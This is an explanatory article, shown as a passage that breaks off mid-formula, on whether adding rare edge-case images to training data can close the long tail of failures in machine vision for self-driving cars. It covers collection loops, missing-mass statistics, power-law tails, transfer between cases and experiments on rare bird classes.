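# Whether adding edge-case training data can close the long tail of rare visual conditions in machine vision

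## Rare visual conditions and the practice of adding them to the training data

Machine vision systems learn to recognise things from labelled photographs and video, and they work best on sights that are common in that data. In driving data, a few kinds of case, such as traffic ahead on a straight road in daylight, make up most of the material and form the *head* of the data. The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a system encounters. An *edge case* (some authors say *corner case*) is a single rare situation that a system's developers had not prepared it for. When a system fails on one, engineers usually collect similar images, add them to the training data and retrain the model. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about whether enough rounds of this would ever eliminate the failures.

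A pedestrian detector, a model that draws a box around each person in a camera image, might miss someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume. Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, published camera video of people dressed like this in Arizona and wrote that it was teaching its system to detect pedestrians "in their many appearances". Google's engineers had taken an interest in Halloween some years before. According to Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* (2015), the few scenes that the holiday supplies are valuable because costumes can change how children move as well as how they look. Halloween is also dangerous for pedestrians, almost 30 of whom die on American roads each 31 October.

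*Transfer* is improvement on a condition that was absent from training, caused by training on another. Adding a few thousand photographs of people in dinosaur costumes might help a detector find only people in dinosaur costumes. It might also help the detector find people dressed as witches and skeletons, or make it depend less on the usual outline of head, shoulders and two legs, so that it also finds a man carrying a mattress. If transfer is wide, a modest number of additions could cover a good part of the tail, whereas narrow transfer would mean photographing every costume.

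### How an image model learns, and why rare examples count for little

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how a neural network learns to label images in a talk transcribed in pharath's *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. A computer represents an image as a grid of brightness values. The network turns this grid into a prediction using a very large number of adjustable connections, whose strengths start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training pairs each image with its correct label. A procedure called backpropagation works out how each connection contributed to the error and adjusts its strength slightly to make the correct label a little more probable. The computer repeats this millions of times.

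The training procedure does not specify which parts of an image matter. Karpathy gave the example of a network trained on random images from Tesla customers' cars. Most of these images show a highway running straight ahead, so the network may predict straight lane lines on a curving residential street. Engineers cannot tell it to look at the paint and ignore the trees. In his account, they can only correct it with labelled data, in this case many images of curving streets with the lines drawn correctly. He said a person can recognise a Japanese spaniel after seeing one, while a network needs thousands of pictures of the breed in different poses, light and surroundings.

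Simple arithmetic explains why a handful of costume images changes so little. Training usually minimises the average error over all *N* images,

L = (1/N) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N),

where ℓ is the error on one image. The pull of each image on the model also depends on how wrong the current prediction is. If a detector gives a real person the probability *p* of being a person, then under the standard error measure (cross-entropy) the pull on its raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data hold a million pedestrians, ten of them in dinosaur costumes, and that *p* is 0.99 for the ordinary ones and 0.05 for the dinosaurs. Each dinosaur pulls 95 times as hard as an ordinary pedestrian. The ordinary ones together still outweigh the dinosaurs by about a thousand to one, and training mostly goes on refining what already works. A large network may memorise the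 ten pictures anyway, but that need not help with the eleventh costume. Engineers can repeat the ten more often during training, which adds weight and no variety. New photographs add both.

### Rare classes, rare conditions and rare combinations

Some classes of object hardly appear in the data at all. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a stop sign that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which he has seen at naval air stations. A *rare condition*, by contrast, is an unusual way for a familiar thing to appear, because of viewpoint, clothing, weather, lighting or setting. The pedestrian in the dinosaur costume is an example, since pedestrians are among the best-represented classes.

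A rare combination is a scene whose elements are all common but seldom appear together. Koopman's example uses a stop sign, a pole and a person. If someone rests a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Twenty kinds of clothing, ten postures, ten kinds of weather and light and fifty settings give 100,000 possible scenes, and a dataset could include every one of those items while lacking nearly all of the scenes.

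Some clothing makes pedestrians harder for machine vision to detect. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic emergency braking and found that clothes which make people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from the braking system, as Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reported. In some runs, the dummy crossing the vehicle's path wore reflective strips on its limbs. The institute's David Kidd, quoted by eDriving, thought that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". If he is right, adding photographs to the training data may not fully solve the problem. Detection at night can also differ by sex. The eight pedestrian detectors tested in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) missed a higher proportion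 of women than of men at night.

Koopman counts as an edge case anything that the training data under-represent, even if it is common in the world, such as women at night, or heavy parkas if all the recording took place in summer. This definition includes cases caused by *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on sunny days is used in the rain. But a long tail exists even without a shift. Koopman compares it to a record of a million lottery tickets, which will probably contain no grand prize even though the lottery has not changed.

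*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formally defines corner cases relative to the training data. Let *P* be the distribution of images *x* and labels *y* in that data. A new image is a corner case if *P*(*x*, *y*) is close to zero. Older schemes list difficult scenarios by example, and they can misclassify situations. One of them classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

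- In a *semantic* corner case, something unfamiliar occupies part of an otherwise ordinary image, such as a bear on a normal street. The probability of the label is close to zero, and so is that of the image region, while the image as a whole remains probable.
- In a *covariate* corner case, the whole image changes but its contents do not: the same street and cars in fog, at night or through a failing sensor. The image is improbable and the labels are familiar.

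The pedestrian in a dinosaur costume fits neither formula neatly. The semantic formula excludes common labels such as "pedestrian", and the covariate formula excludes the scene because the street around the dinosaur looks normal. Schmidt and colleagues describe unknown variants of known categories as semantic, but their formula includes them only if the labels are as fine as "person in a dinosaur costume". An engineer who checks a dataset by label will find many pedestrians and no sign that costumed ones are missing.

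A rare condition such as fog also varies in degree. Schmidt and colleagues tested models on street scenes with artificial fog of three densities. One model scored 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the thickest, on a 100-point measure of how well it outlines objects.

By their definition, particular data are no longer a corner case once they are added to the training set. From this, they conclude that developers can resolve corner cases by adding specific samples. That is true of the dataset by definition, but it doesn't establish how the retrained model will behave. The detector may still miss dinosaurs even after ten samples raise their probability in the dataset above zero.

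### The collection loop

Companies now routinely add rare conditions to their training data. Tesla calls this process the data engine, and others call it a flywheel; a plainer term is *collection loop*. For the missed dinosaur, it would work as follows.

1. **Detect a failure.** A safety driver brakes for a person the detector missed, or the network's output shows high uncertainty. Tesla also runs new networks in "shadow mode", in which they make predictions without controlling the car, and its software looks for predictions that turn out wrong. By 2021 the company had written 221 triggers that make its cars save a scene, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*.
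2. **Search the logs for similar images.** Engineers give a few examples to a search tool, which returns more from the fleet's recordings or asks the cars to send new ones.
3. **Label them.** People draw the correct boxes, which is slow and expensive. Some labels cost almost nothing: to teach a network to predict when another car will cut in, Tesla's software found recorded lane changes, rewound the video and marked the earlier frames. This can yield about half a million images.
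4. **Retrain** the network on the old and new data together.
5. **Test for regressions**, that is, for things that used to work and no longer do. A detector fresh from dinosaur training might report a person wherever a car dealer has put out an inflatable figure. Tesla also turns failed images into permanent tests, to check that the original fault has gone.
6. **Redeploy**, often in shadow mode first, and begin again.

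Dynamically Typed noted that the dataset behind Tesla's 2021 camera-only release had been through seven rounds and held six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second videos.

Karpathy's main example in 2019 was a car with a bicycle mounted on the back. The network detected a car and a bicycle, which he granted was "kind of correct", but the planning software needed a single object. His team gathered more such images and labelled each as one car, and the detector improved, though pharath's transcript contains no figure for the gain. The network had already detected both objects, and the new data trained it to report them as one. Training a detector to find a person it misses entirely may well be harder.

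The first two steps limit what the others can achieve. A failure enters the loop only if some trigger catches it. When a driverless car passes at a safe distance from a person in a dinosaur costume it hasn't detected, no driver brakes, and the model may not register uncertainty either. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases. The search step then determines how broadly the model can learn from the failure. A search for similar colours and shapes returns green inflatables, while a search for people whose clothing hides their outline returns witches, mascots and perhaps the man with the mattress.

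### Three meanings of closing the tail

People who argue over whether data can close the tail do not always have the same achievement in mind. It can mean any of these:

- *Every known case is fixed.* The detector finds the person in each costume on the company's list of past failures. Engineers can check this with a fixed set of test images.
- *New surprises are rare enough for the use.* Unfamiliar costumes still defeat the detector now and then, but seldom enough that the remaining harm is acceptable. What counts as enough depends on the job and the scale. A photo-sorting program can miss a dinosaur every day.
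- *No surprises are left.* Nothing that can appear in front of the camera would defeat the detector. The *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds of case that have not yet appeared in the data, would have to be zero or harmless.

Hardly anyone in the industry promises to eliminate surprises, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. The dispute is over how rare surprises must become, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has estimated how many miles of driving that requires. Pplware's *Elon Musk afirma* (2026) recalled that an earlier company plan called for 6 billion miles to win worldwide regulatory approval. In a January 2026 post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Musk raised the requirement for safe driving without supervision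 to roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity".

Tesla's cars have since passed that mark. Carscoops, a car news site, reported that they had driven 10.03 billion miles with the company's supervised Full Self-Driving software engaged, but that there was no general unsupervised version. In October 2026, Tesla set the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, at first only where its own robotaxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that the software would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He added that availability would depend on regulators (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Robotaxis*).

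Tesla passed 10 billion miles without releasing a general unsupervised version, but this does not refute the idea behind Musk's figure, since he said "roughly" and gave no derivation. Miles are still a poor unit because, by Karpathy's account, a random sample of them is mostly straight highway. What counts as "rare enough" also depends on how much the fleet drives. At the 29 million miles a day that Carscoops gave for Tesla's fleet, a surprise that occurs once in ten million miles would occur about three times a day.

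### The main positions

Tesla holds that a large enough fleet will encounter the cases its software needs to learn. Pplware reported that its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the tail is too long for most people to grasp, and the company argues that rivals with fewer cars will struggle for this reason. Koopman thinks the tail is probably too heavy for data collection to exhaust in the foreseeable future. He accepts that the aim is to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, but says this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Others put more weight on what the data contain than on how much there is. Karpathy asked for data that were varied and real as well as plentiful, while *Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Production*, published by Datagen, which sells synthetic images, recommends generating scenes that are too costly or dangerous to film. Still others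 doubt that the tail needs closing, provided that the system handles unfamiliar cases safely. Waymo runs a separate onboard check on every path its driving software proposes, and Koopman regards remote human assistants as indispensable for now, though they can help only if the car detects that it needs them. Many people hold more than one of these views, and Waymo, for example, also trains on the unusual cases it finds.

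## The statistics of cases not yet seen

Musk's figure of 10 billion miles and Koopman's doubt that data collection can exhaust the tail both depend on an unknown rate, which is how quickly new kinds of case stop turning up as a fleet keeps driving. Biologists face the same problem when they count species. The mathematics of this problem gives definite answers once someone specifies how probability is spread over the rare kinds, but the answers differ enormously depending on what is specified.

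### Missing mass

Suppose that everything a camera records belongs to some kind, and that each kind has a fixed probability *p* of appearing next. After *n* observations, some kinds have appeared and others haven't. The missing mass, the combined probability of those that haven't, is the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. A kind with probability *p* escapes *n* independent observations with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

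E[Mₙ] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all kinds, seen and unseen. Common kinds add almost nothing to it, because nearly all of them have appeared. Nor does any single very rare kind add much. A costume that turns up once in 10 million observations has probably not appeared after the first million, yet it contributes only about 0.00001%. If there are a million such costumes, mascots and awkward loads, however, they contribute about 9% between them.

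Nobody can work out this sum directly, because it needs the probabilities of kinds that are absent from the record. The Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids the problem. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, by the number of observations:

Mₙ ≈ N₁ / n.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 oddities, and 400 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next oddity will be of a new kind is 400/10,000, or 4%. This works because only those 400 would have been new if they had arrived last. Every other oddity has a match among the remaining 9,999. If the order of arrival is random, the next oddity should be new about 4% of the time.

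In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman similarly recommends that developers measure progress by how often they discover a new edge case. A million miles without one would mean that further collection is no longer worthwhile, but he warns that it wouldn't mean they had found them all. By a standard calculation, if new kinds of edge case arrive at random, the true rate could still be as high as three per million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that drives 29 million miles a day, the figure Carscoops gave for Tesla, could meet 87 new kinds daily.

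Both methods assume that observations are independent and that their source does not change. In 2019, Koopman, Kane and Black gave reasons to doubt this for vehicle fleets. Strange-looking pedestrians appear together, at Halloween and Mardi Gras, and a blizzard or wildfire affects every car in a region at once. A log that runs from January to September might contain few kinds of pedestrian seen only once, and so give a reassuring estimate the day before Halloween. The Good-Turing estimate also weights all kinds equally, so a new kind of litter counts as much as a new kind of pedestrian.

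### Two ways for the tail to thin out

Imagine first that there are exactly 1,000 kinds of oddity, all equally likely. When *k* of them have appeared, the chance that the next observation is new is (1,000 − *k*)/1,000, and the average wait for a new one is the inverse of that. Adding up the waits gives

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,500 observations.

With 1,000 equally common kinds, this is the coupon collector's problem, and the last kind alone takes 1,000 observations on average. The missing mass falls exponentially, as (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ. It is 37% after 1,000 observations, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more observations, so the collection loop would eventually cover almost all cases.

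Suppose the probabilities follow a power law. Rank the kinds from the most common down, and let the kind at rank *r* have probability *C r*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is a constant and the tail exponent *a* is greater than 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The most common kind is 100 times as probable as the tenth when *a* = 2, but only about 18 times as probable when *a* = 1.25. The missing mass then follows in three steps.

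1. After *n* observations, a kind has probably appeared if its expected count *np* is above 1. The boundary lies where *nCr*⁻ᵃ = 1, at rank r* = (Cn)^(1/a).
2. The kinds beyond that rank have a combined probability of about C/(a − 1) × (r*)^(1−a).
3. Substituting the boundary from step 1 shows that the missing mass falls in proportion to n^−(1−1/a).

A developer must therefore multiply the data by 10^(a/(a−1)) to cut the missing mass to a tenth. The last column below comes from the exact sum for a pure power law.

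| Tail exponent *a* | Missing mass falls as | Data needed for a tenfold cut | Chance that the next is new after 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^−0.67 | about 30 times as much | 0.09% |
| 2 | n^−0.5 | 100 times | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | n^−0.33 | 1,000 times | 4% |
| 1.25 | n^−0.2 | 100,000 times | 17% |

With *a* = 1.25, a billion observations reduce the chance of seeing something new from 17% to 1.7%, and another tenfold reduction takes 100 trillion. The number of real kinds is finite, so the decline must eventually become exponential, but only after the data include most of the rarest kinds.

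The same rate appears in the theory of how neural networks improve with data. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Hutter predicted in 2021 that the error of a simple learner on power-law data would fall with exponent α/(1 + α), which equals 1 − 1/*a* when α = *a* − 1. A learner that masters each kind from one example and knows nothing about kinds it hasn't seen makes errors only on the missing mass.

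### Fixing surprises one at a time

Koopman's version of the argument needs no power law. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asks where a developer will be after a billion miles of testing, if the car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. He compares two cases:

- There are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
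- There are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1,000 of them, or 1%. The engineers fix those, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two cars look the same at the start of testing because they have the same failure rate. In the second case, the team fixes a thousand bugs, and the car is hardly any safer even though every repair works. All kinds are equally likely in both examples, so the second is the coupon collector's problem with too many coupons. Seeing all 100,000 kinds would take about 1.2 trillion miles. Collecting fails there because so much of the probability lies in kinds too rare to have appeared yet, and a heavy power-law tail is one way this can happen.

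Koopman offered these numbers as illustrations, and on the next slide he labelled the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". By 2020 he was firmer and wrote of "an essentially infinite number of edge cases". His rule of thumb was that the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the trouble. A system that assists a human driver can stop at those, since helping nine times out of ten is still a gain, but a driverless car has to handle the rest too. He also told of a self-driving test vehicle in Australia that miscalculated its distance from kangaroos because its software treated an animal's feet as always on the ground. Simulation without kangaroos would not have exposed the fault, even over a billion miles.

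Early rounds of collection can still help under his argument. A company that has just started is probably working on the common edge cases, where each fix removes a noticeable share of the failures. Later, the rate of new faults can stay flat even as the number fixed rises steadily. The company may find this hard to notice because its engineers are still finding and fixing faults at the same pace.

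Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise industry safety standards for emphasising hazards that someone has specifically identified. Some developers have also given up on listing every case. Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew (2026) that trying to collect every edge case is "the game of Pokemon" and doesn't work, though he was speaking mainly of human behaviour that a car must reason about.

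### Rare cases that the data contain

A model may fail on a rare case even when its training data include examples. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a comment in *Nature Communications*, argues that the safety problem depends on the rarity of dangerous events and the great many variables in play at once, such as weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. It calls whether the distribution has a long tail "not essential" to the problem. Ordinary examples far outnumber the few informative ones.

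Their mathematics treats training as an estimation problem. At each step, the computer averages the adjustments to the network's connections over a batch of examples. The average is an estimate of the best direction, the gradient. Suppose that only a set *B* of rare events has anything to teach, and that the ordinary examples contribute zero on average. The ordinary examples still add random noise. Under one further assumption, the average over all the data has a variance at least 10ʳ times that of an average which counts only the rare events, where

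r = −log₁₀ P(B).

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, *r*. Because *r* is a base-10 logarithm, 10ʳ equals 1/P(B), so a one-in-a-million event multiplies the variance by a million.

The theorem also assumes that ordinary and rare examples pull on the network about equally hard. Liu and Feng say this is roughly true when training begins and the connections are random. It is much less true of a detector that already works. In the earlier invented example, ten of a million pedestrians wear dinosaur costumes, so the theorem's factor would be 100,000. But once the detector works, the ordinary pedestrians in this example pull with a strength of 0.01 and the costumed ones with 0.95. Variance depends on the squares of these strengths, so the factor drops to about 12. A working detector still suffers from the noise, but far less than the theorem suggests.

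Other parts of their case don't depend on that assumption. In safety-critical perception, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Progress also makes the problem worse, since a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from. The dangerous event may also be a run of errors, where the detector misclassifies an object in frame after frame, and such runs are rarer than single errors.

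Liu and Feng's first proposed remedy is to select rare events for training. Their theorem supports this, because leaving out uninformative data removes noise without biasing the result. They admit that deciding which events count as rare and important is hard. Selection also works only on events that someone has recorded, so it does not change the missing mass. They also propose driving defensively enough that fewer dangerous situations arise, and developing models that generalise and reason better. They point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

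Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, makes a stronger claim about noise. Its post *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that the data needed to learn a case grow with the square of its rarity. The post presents the company's own view and ends by directing readers to a Mobileye tool meant to get around the problem.

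They reason as follows. Over *T* training steps, an example with probability *p* appears about *pT* times, and each appearance pushes the network in the same useful direction. Meanwhile, many common scenes have more than one right answer. A driver could pass an obstacle on either side, but the recording shows only one choice. A network that has correctly learned to rate both sides as equally good still gets a push to the left from one recording and to the right from the next. These pushes cancel on average, but like the steps of a random walk they leave a drift that grows with √T. If the input has *d* dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that the rare example needs. Signal divided by noise is then

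pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td),

and learning the example reliably requires a ratio of at least about 1, which means *T* ≥ 1/(*dp*²). A case ten times as rare needs a hundred times the data. With *d* = 1,000, something that occurs once in a million examples would take about a billion training steps to learn, although on average it first appears within a million.

For power-law data, this halves the exponent in the table above. Cutting the error tenfold would then take 10,000 times as much data at *a* = 2, and 10 billion times as much at *a* = 1.25.

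Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived this for a very small network, with one hidden layer, on artificial data in which 90% of the examples are of a single common type, each labeled by coin toss. They conjecture that deep networks would do worse. The noise never fades because the common examples have random labels. This is a fair model of an end-to-end system that learns to drive by imitating recorded human choices, but a poor model of a pedestrian detector. An ordinary photograph of a person has one correct label, so the training updates from such photographs shrink as the detector improves. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that imitation alone will cover rare driving situations than to doubt that a detector can learn to recognize people in dinosaur costumes.

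### Combinations of familiar things

The number of possible scenes is another reason to expect a large missing mass. In *Deep Nets* (2018), Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu warned that computer vision faces a combinatorial explosion as researchers take on more complex tasks in real-world conditions. They expected deep networks and other methods based on large datasets to be part of the solution, but thought the field would also need complementary approaches.

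Suppose a street scene varies by ten factors, such as clothing, posture, weather and camera angle, and each factor has five possible values. There are only 50 single values, but 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. An eleventh factor with five values would add five single values and multiply the number of combinations by five.

How much this matters depends on what makes the model fail. If it handles each factor separately, it needs to learn only 50 values. If failures come from pairs of factors, such as yellow clothing against a yellow machine, there are 1,125 pairs to cover. A few dozen well-chosen images could include all of them, because each image contains 45 pairs. A developer faces the full 9.8 million combinations only if each one is a separate problem. Some failures do depend on several factors at once, since Koopman's example of a person resting a hand on a stop sign involves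 a pole, a hand, a sign and the person's job. Experiments that withhold combinations from training can show how common such failures are.

Many of the unseen combinations will also be easy. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if it never came up during development. A detector that finds people in rain and people on crutches may well find a person on crutches in the rain. A commenter on *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that there can be many kinds of failure with a low combined probability, so a developer might still build a car that drives better than people do by fixing problems one at a time. The commenter is right that the number of kinds alone doesn't determine the risk, since a million kinds of failure with a combined probability of one in a trillion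 could be ignored. Koopman's second example is worrying because he gave its 100,000 kinds a combined rate of one per million miles.

### What counts as one case

All these calculations count cases as if the model learned each one separately. If training on one costume also fixes others through transfer, the whole group should count as one case.

Suppose that the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second example fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing any member fixes its whole family. The 1,000 surprises in the first billion miles then reach about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises rises to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million without transfer. After 10 billion miles it would be about 22 billion miles. Perfect transfer within each family would make this otherwise hopeless case nearly as tractable as the one with 100 kinds. Koopman wrote in *Heavy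 Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but he still expected cars to need a way to detect surprises.

Transfer does less under a power law. Suppose that transfer groups kinds of similar frequency into families of 100. The families then follow a power law with the same exponent, and the missing mass falls as much as it would with 100 times the data. It falls to a tenth of its previous value at *a* = 2, but only to two-fifths at *a* = 1.25. Transfer would change the exponent only if the families grew larger further down the tail, so that a late fix repaired more kinds than an early one. That could happen if the model stopped relying on a general cue, such as visible legs, and could then recognise people in thousands of outfits that no camera had yet recorded.

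In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) deliberately make this change of unit, and they call the tail of scenarios huge but "enumerable". Their tool, Meteor, uses a vision-language model to find failures that share a cause and describe that cause. In one example, the model's proposed explanation was that a detector needed to see a head, torso and legs, and so scored people too low when they wore bulky clothing or their legs were hidden. Meteor then searches Mobileye's recordings using phrases such as "draped clothing person", checks that the detector does worse than usual on the results, and passes them on for training.

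That is a claim about the number of families, but the post includes no count of them and no error rates from before and after training. Being able to name any scenario doesn't limit how many there are. Meteor also starts from failures on the training data, so a kind absent from that data can benefit only if other members of its family are present.

Theories of learning give some support to both ways of counting. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a model that performs well may have to memorise rare examples. Feldman informally defines a model as having memorised a training example's label if it gives that label after training with the example but probably wouldn't have done so without it. A detector that recognises the dinosaur costume in a photograph only because that photograph was in its training set has memorised its label. Such memorisation can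 help when data have a long tail, because an example that appears once may be the model's only information about a small group of future cases. Feldman showed that a model that ignores such examples can't come close to the lowest achievable error.

Suppose that 70 kinds appear exactly twice in the log of 10,000 oddities. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate then implies that kinds seen exactly once will make up about 2 × 70/10,000, or 1.4%, of future oddities. Memorising all 400 one-off examples could at best prevent errors on that 1.4%, and would not help with the 4% that will be of a new kind. Feldman's theory therefore gives a good reason to keep rare examples in the data, but in its basic form it implies that each has a narrow effect.

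The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that Feldman and Zhang later found support for the theory in image classification, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea, suggesting that a model that has memorised rare features can also handle new combinations of them. If so, a photograph of a costume and a photograph of a person on crutches could together help a model handle a person on crutches in a costume, and the developer's list would be closer to 50 values than to 9.8 million combinations.

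*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks learn skills in discrete chunks, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. One chunk might apply to many sights. Recognising a person from the way they move, for example, would help with every costume that leaves the movement visible, so on this account the long tail should be counted in skills rather than costumes. But the paper also assumes that how often skills are needed follows a power law, and uses this to explain the slow, steady improvement that larger models and datasets bring. A network would learn broad skills early, and a long tail of more rarely needed skills would remain. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on toy datasets and language models, but not on visual conditions, and they call their finding of a power law in the language models tentative.

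### The unmeasured exponent

None of these arguments includes a measured value of *a* for the visual conditions that a camera meets on real roads. Lowering *a* from 2 to 1.25 raises the data needed from 100 times as much to 100,000 times as much, so much of the dispute between Tesla and its critics depends on a number that neither side has supplied. Feldman notes that the frequencies of object classes in modern visual recognition datasets follow power laws, but counting by class groups a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume with all other pedestrians. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a power law to records of human and automated driving from several continents, including rare and dangerous manoeuvres, but it describes how vehicles behave, which has no necessary connection with how things look.

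A company with a well-sorted log could make a rough estimate. Under a power law, the number of different kinds seen, *K*, grows as n^(1/a), so new kinds arrive at a rate of K/(an) per observation. The Good-Turing estimate of the same rate is N₁/n. Setting the two equal gives

a ≈ K / N₁,

the number of kinds seen divided by the number seen once. If the 10,000 oddities belong to 600 kinds and 400 of these appear once, *a* is about 1.5, and a tenfold cut in surprises needs a thousand times the data.

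The result depends on how the staff sort the log. If they split the same oddities more finely, into 1,000 kinds of which 800 appear once, *a* falls to 1.25 and the requirement rises to 100,000 times. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a "case" can be anything from a whole driving situation to a changed patch of pixels. For closing the tail, two sights belong to the same kind if training on one fixes the model's failure on the other. Establishing that requires retraining a model and testing it on sights it has not seen, not just sorting pictures.

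## How accuracy depends on the number of training images

Researchers have run many such experiments, but mostly on rare classes, because a program can count images by their class labels. Accuracy on a class rises with the number of training images of it, and each further gain usually requires several times as many images as the last. It is less clear how well images of other things can substitute for missing ones.

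### Ten times the images, half the errors

In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) measured both effects on photographs from eBird, a website where birdwatchers record what they see. They trained a classifier, a model that gives each photograph one label, on sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 species. Within a set, every species had the same number of images, between 10 and 10,000. They tested it on 30 new photographs of each species, taken by as many different photographers as possible.

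With 1,000 species, accuracy rose from 33.2% at 10 images per species to 71.5% at 100. With ten species, it rose from 55.6% at 10 images per species to 74% at 100, 88.6% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. The number of species made little difference once each had 100 images.

Van Horn and Perona report that the error rate more than doubles each time the number of images is cut to a tenth. Most of their figures fit this pattern. With 1,000 species, a tenfold cut in images raises the error from 28.5% to 66.8%, a factor of 2.3, although the factor is only 1.7 at the low end of the ten-species series. If each tenfold increase in images exactly halves the error, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as many images. A few thousand keen birdwatchers took about a year to collect the photographs, and Van Horn and Perona estimate that collecting 10,000 images for each of the top 2,000 species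 would take a century.

The eBird collection also has a measured tail exponent, unlike the road conditions in dispute. Beyond the most common species, the number of photographs of a species falls with its rank *r* as r^−1.71. The earlier formula for missing mass implies that reducing the chance that the next photograph shows a new species to a tenth of its current value would take about 250 times as many photographs, as long as there are still new species to find.

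### Images of other species

Van Horn and Perona also gave some species far more images than others. Three of their comparisons start from 1,000 species with 10 images each and add between 90,000 and 100,000 images, but distribute them differently among the species. The scores below are for the 900 or 990 species outside the group given more images.

| Where the extra images went | Accuracy on the other species | The same, with favoured species ruled out as answers |
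|---|---|---|
| 90 more for every species | 33.2% → 71.6% | 33.4% → 71.8% |
| 990 more for each of 100 species | 34.0% → 38.6% | 35.0% → 50.9% |
| 9,990 more for each of 10 species | 33.2% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 37.8% |

They concluded from the middle column that transfer between classes was negligible, because nearly 100,000 extra bird photographs barely improved accuracy on birds that weren't in them.

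The last column makes that conclusion look too strong. It reports a test that leaves out photographs of the favoured species and lets the classifier choose only among the others. In that test, the extra images of 100 common species raise accuracy on the rest by 16 points. The network had learned features that help with rare birds, but in the ordinary test it often labelled those birds as a common species. The same number of extra photographs also helped the other species far more when they covered 100 species than when they covered 10. If visual conditions behave like species, a developer who wants transfer might therefore do better with a few pictures each of many odd outfits than with thousands of pictures of dinosaur costumes.

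Transfer also occurred in the other direction. A network trained only on ten species, with 100 images each, scored 74% on them. Adding 990 more species with 100 images each to the training data raised the score on the original ten to 85.6%, again with the other species ruled out as answers.

### Rebalancing the data a developer already has

If a model mistakes rare birds for common ones, correcting its bias toward common species may partly help. Many methods try to do this without new images. One is to show rare classes more often during training, but when Van Horn and Perona sampled every species equally often, accuracy on the rare species fell in two of their sets, from 34.2% to 32.1% in one and from 38.6% to 33.5% in the other.

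Class-balanced weighting, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2019, multiplies the error on each image by a weight that depends on the size of its class. The simplest weight is 1/*n* for a class with *n* images. Cui's method replaces *n* with an "effective number" of images,

Eₙ = (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b),

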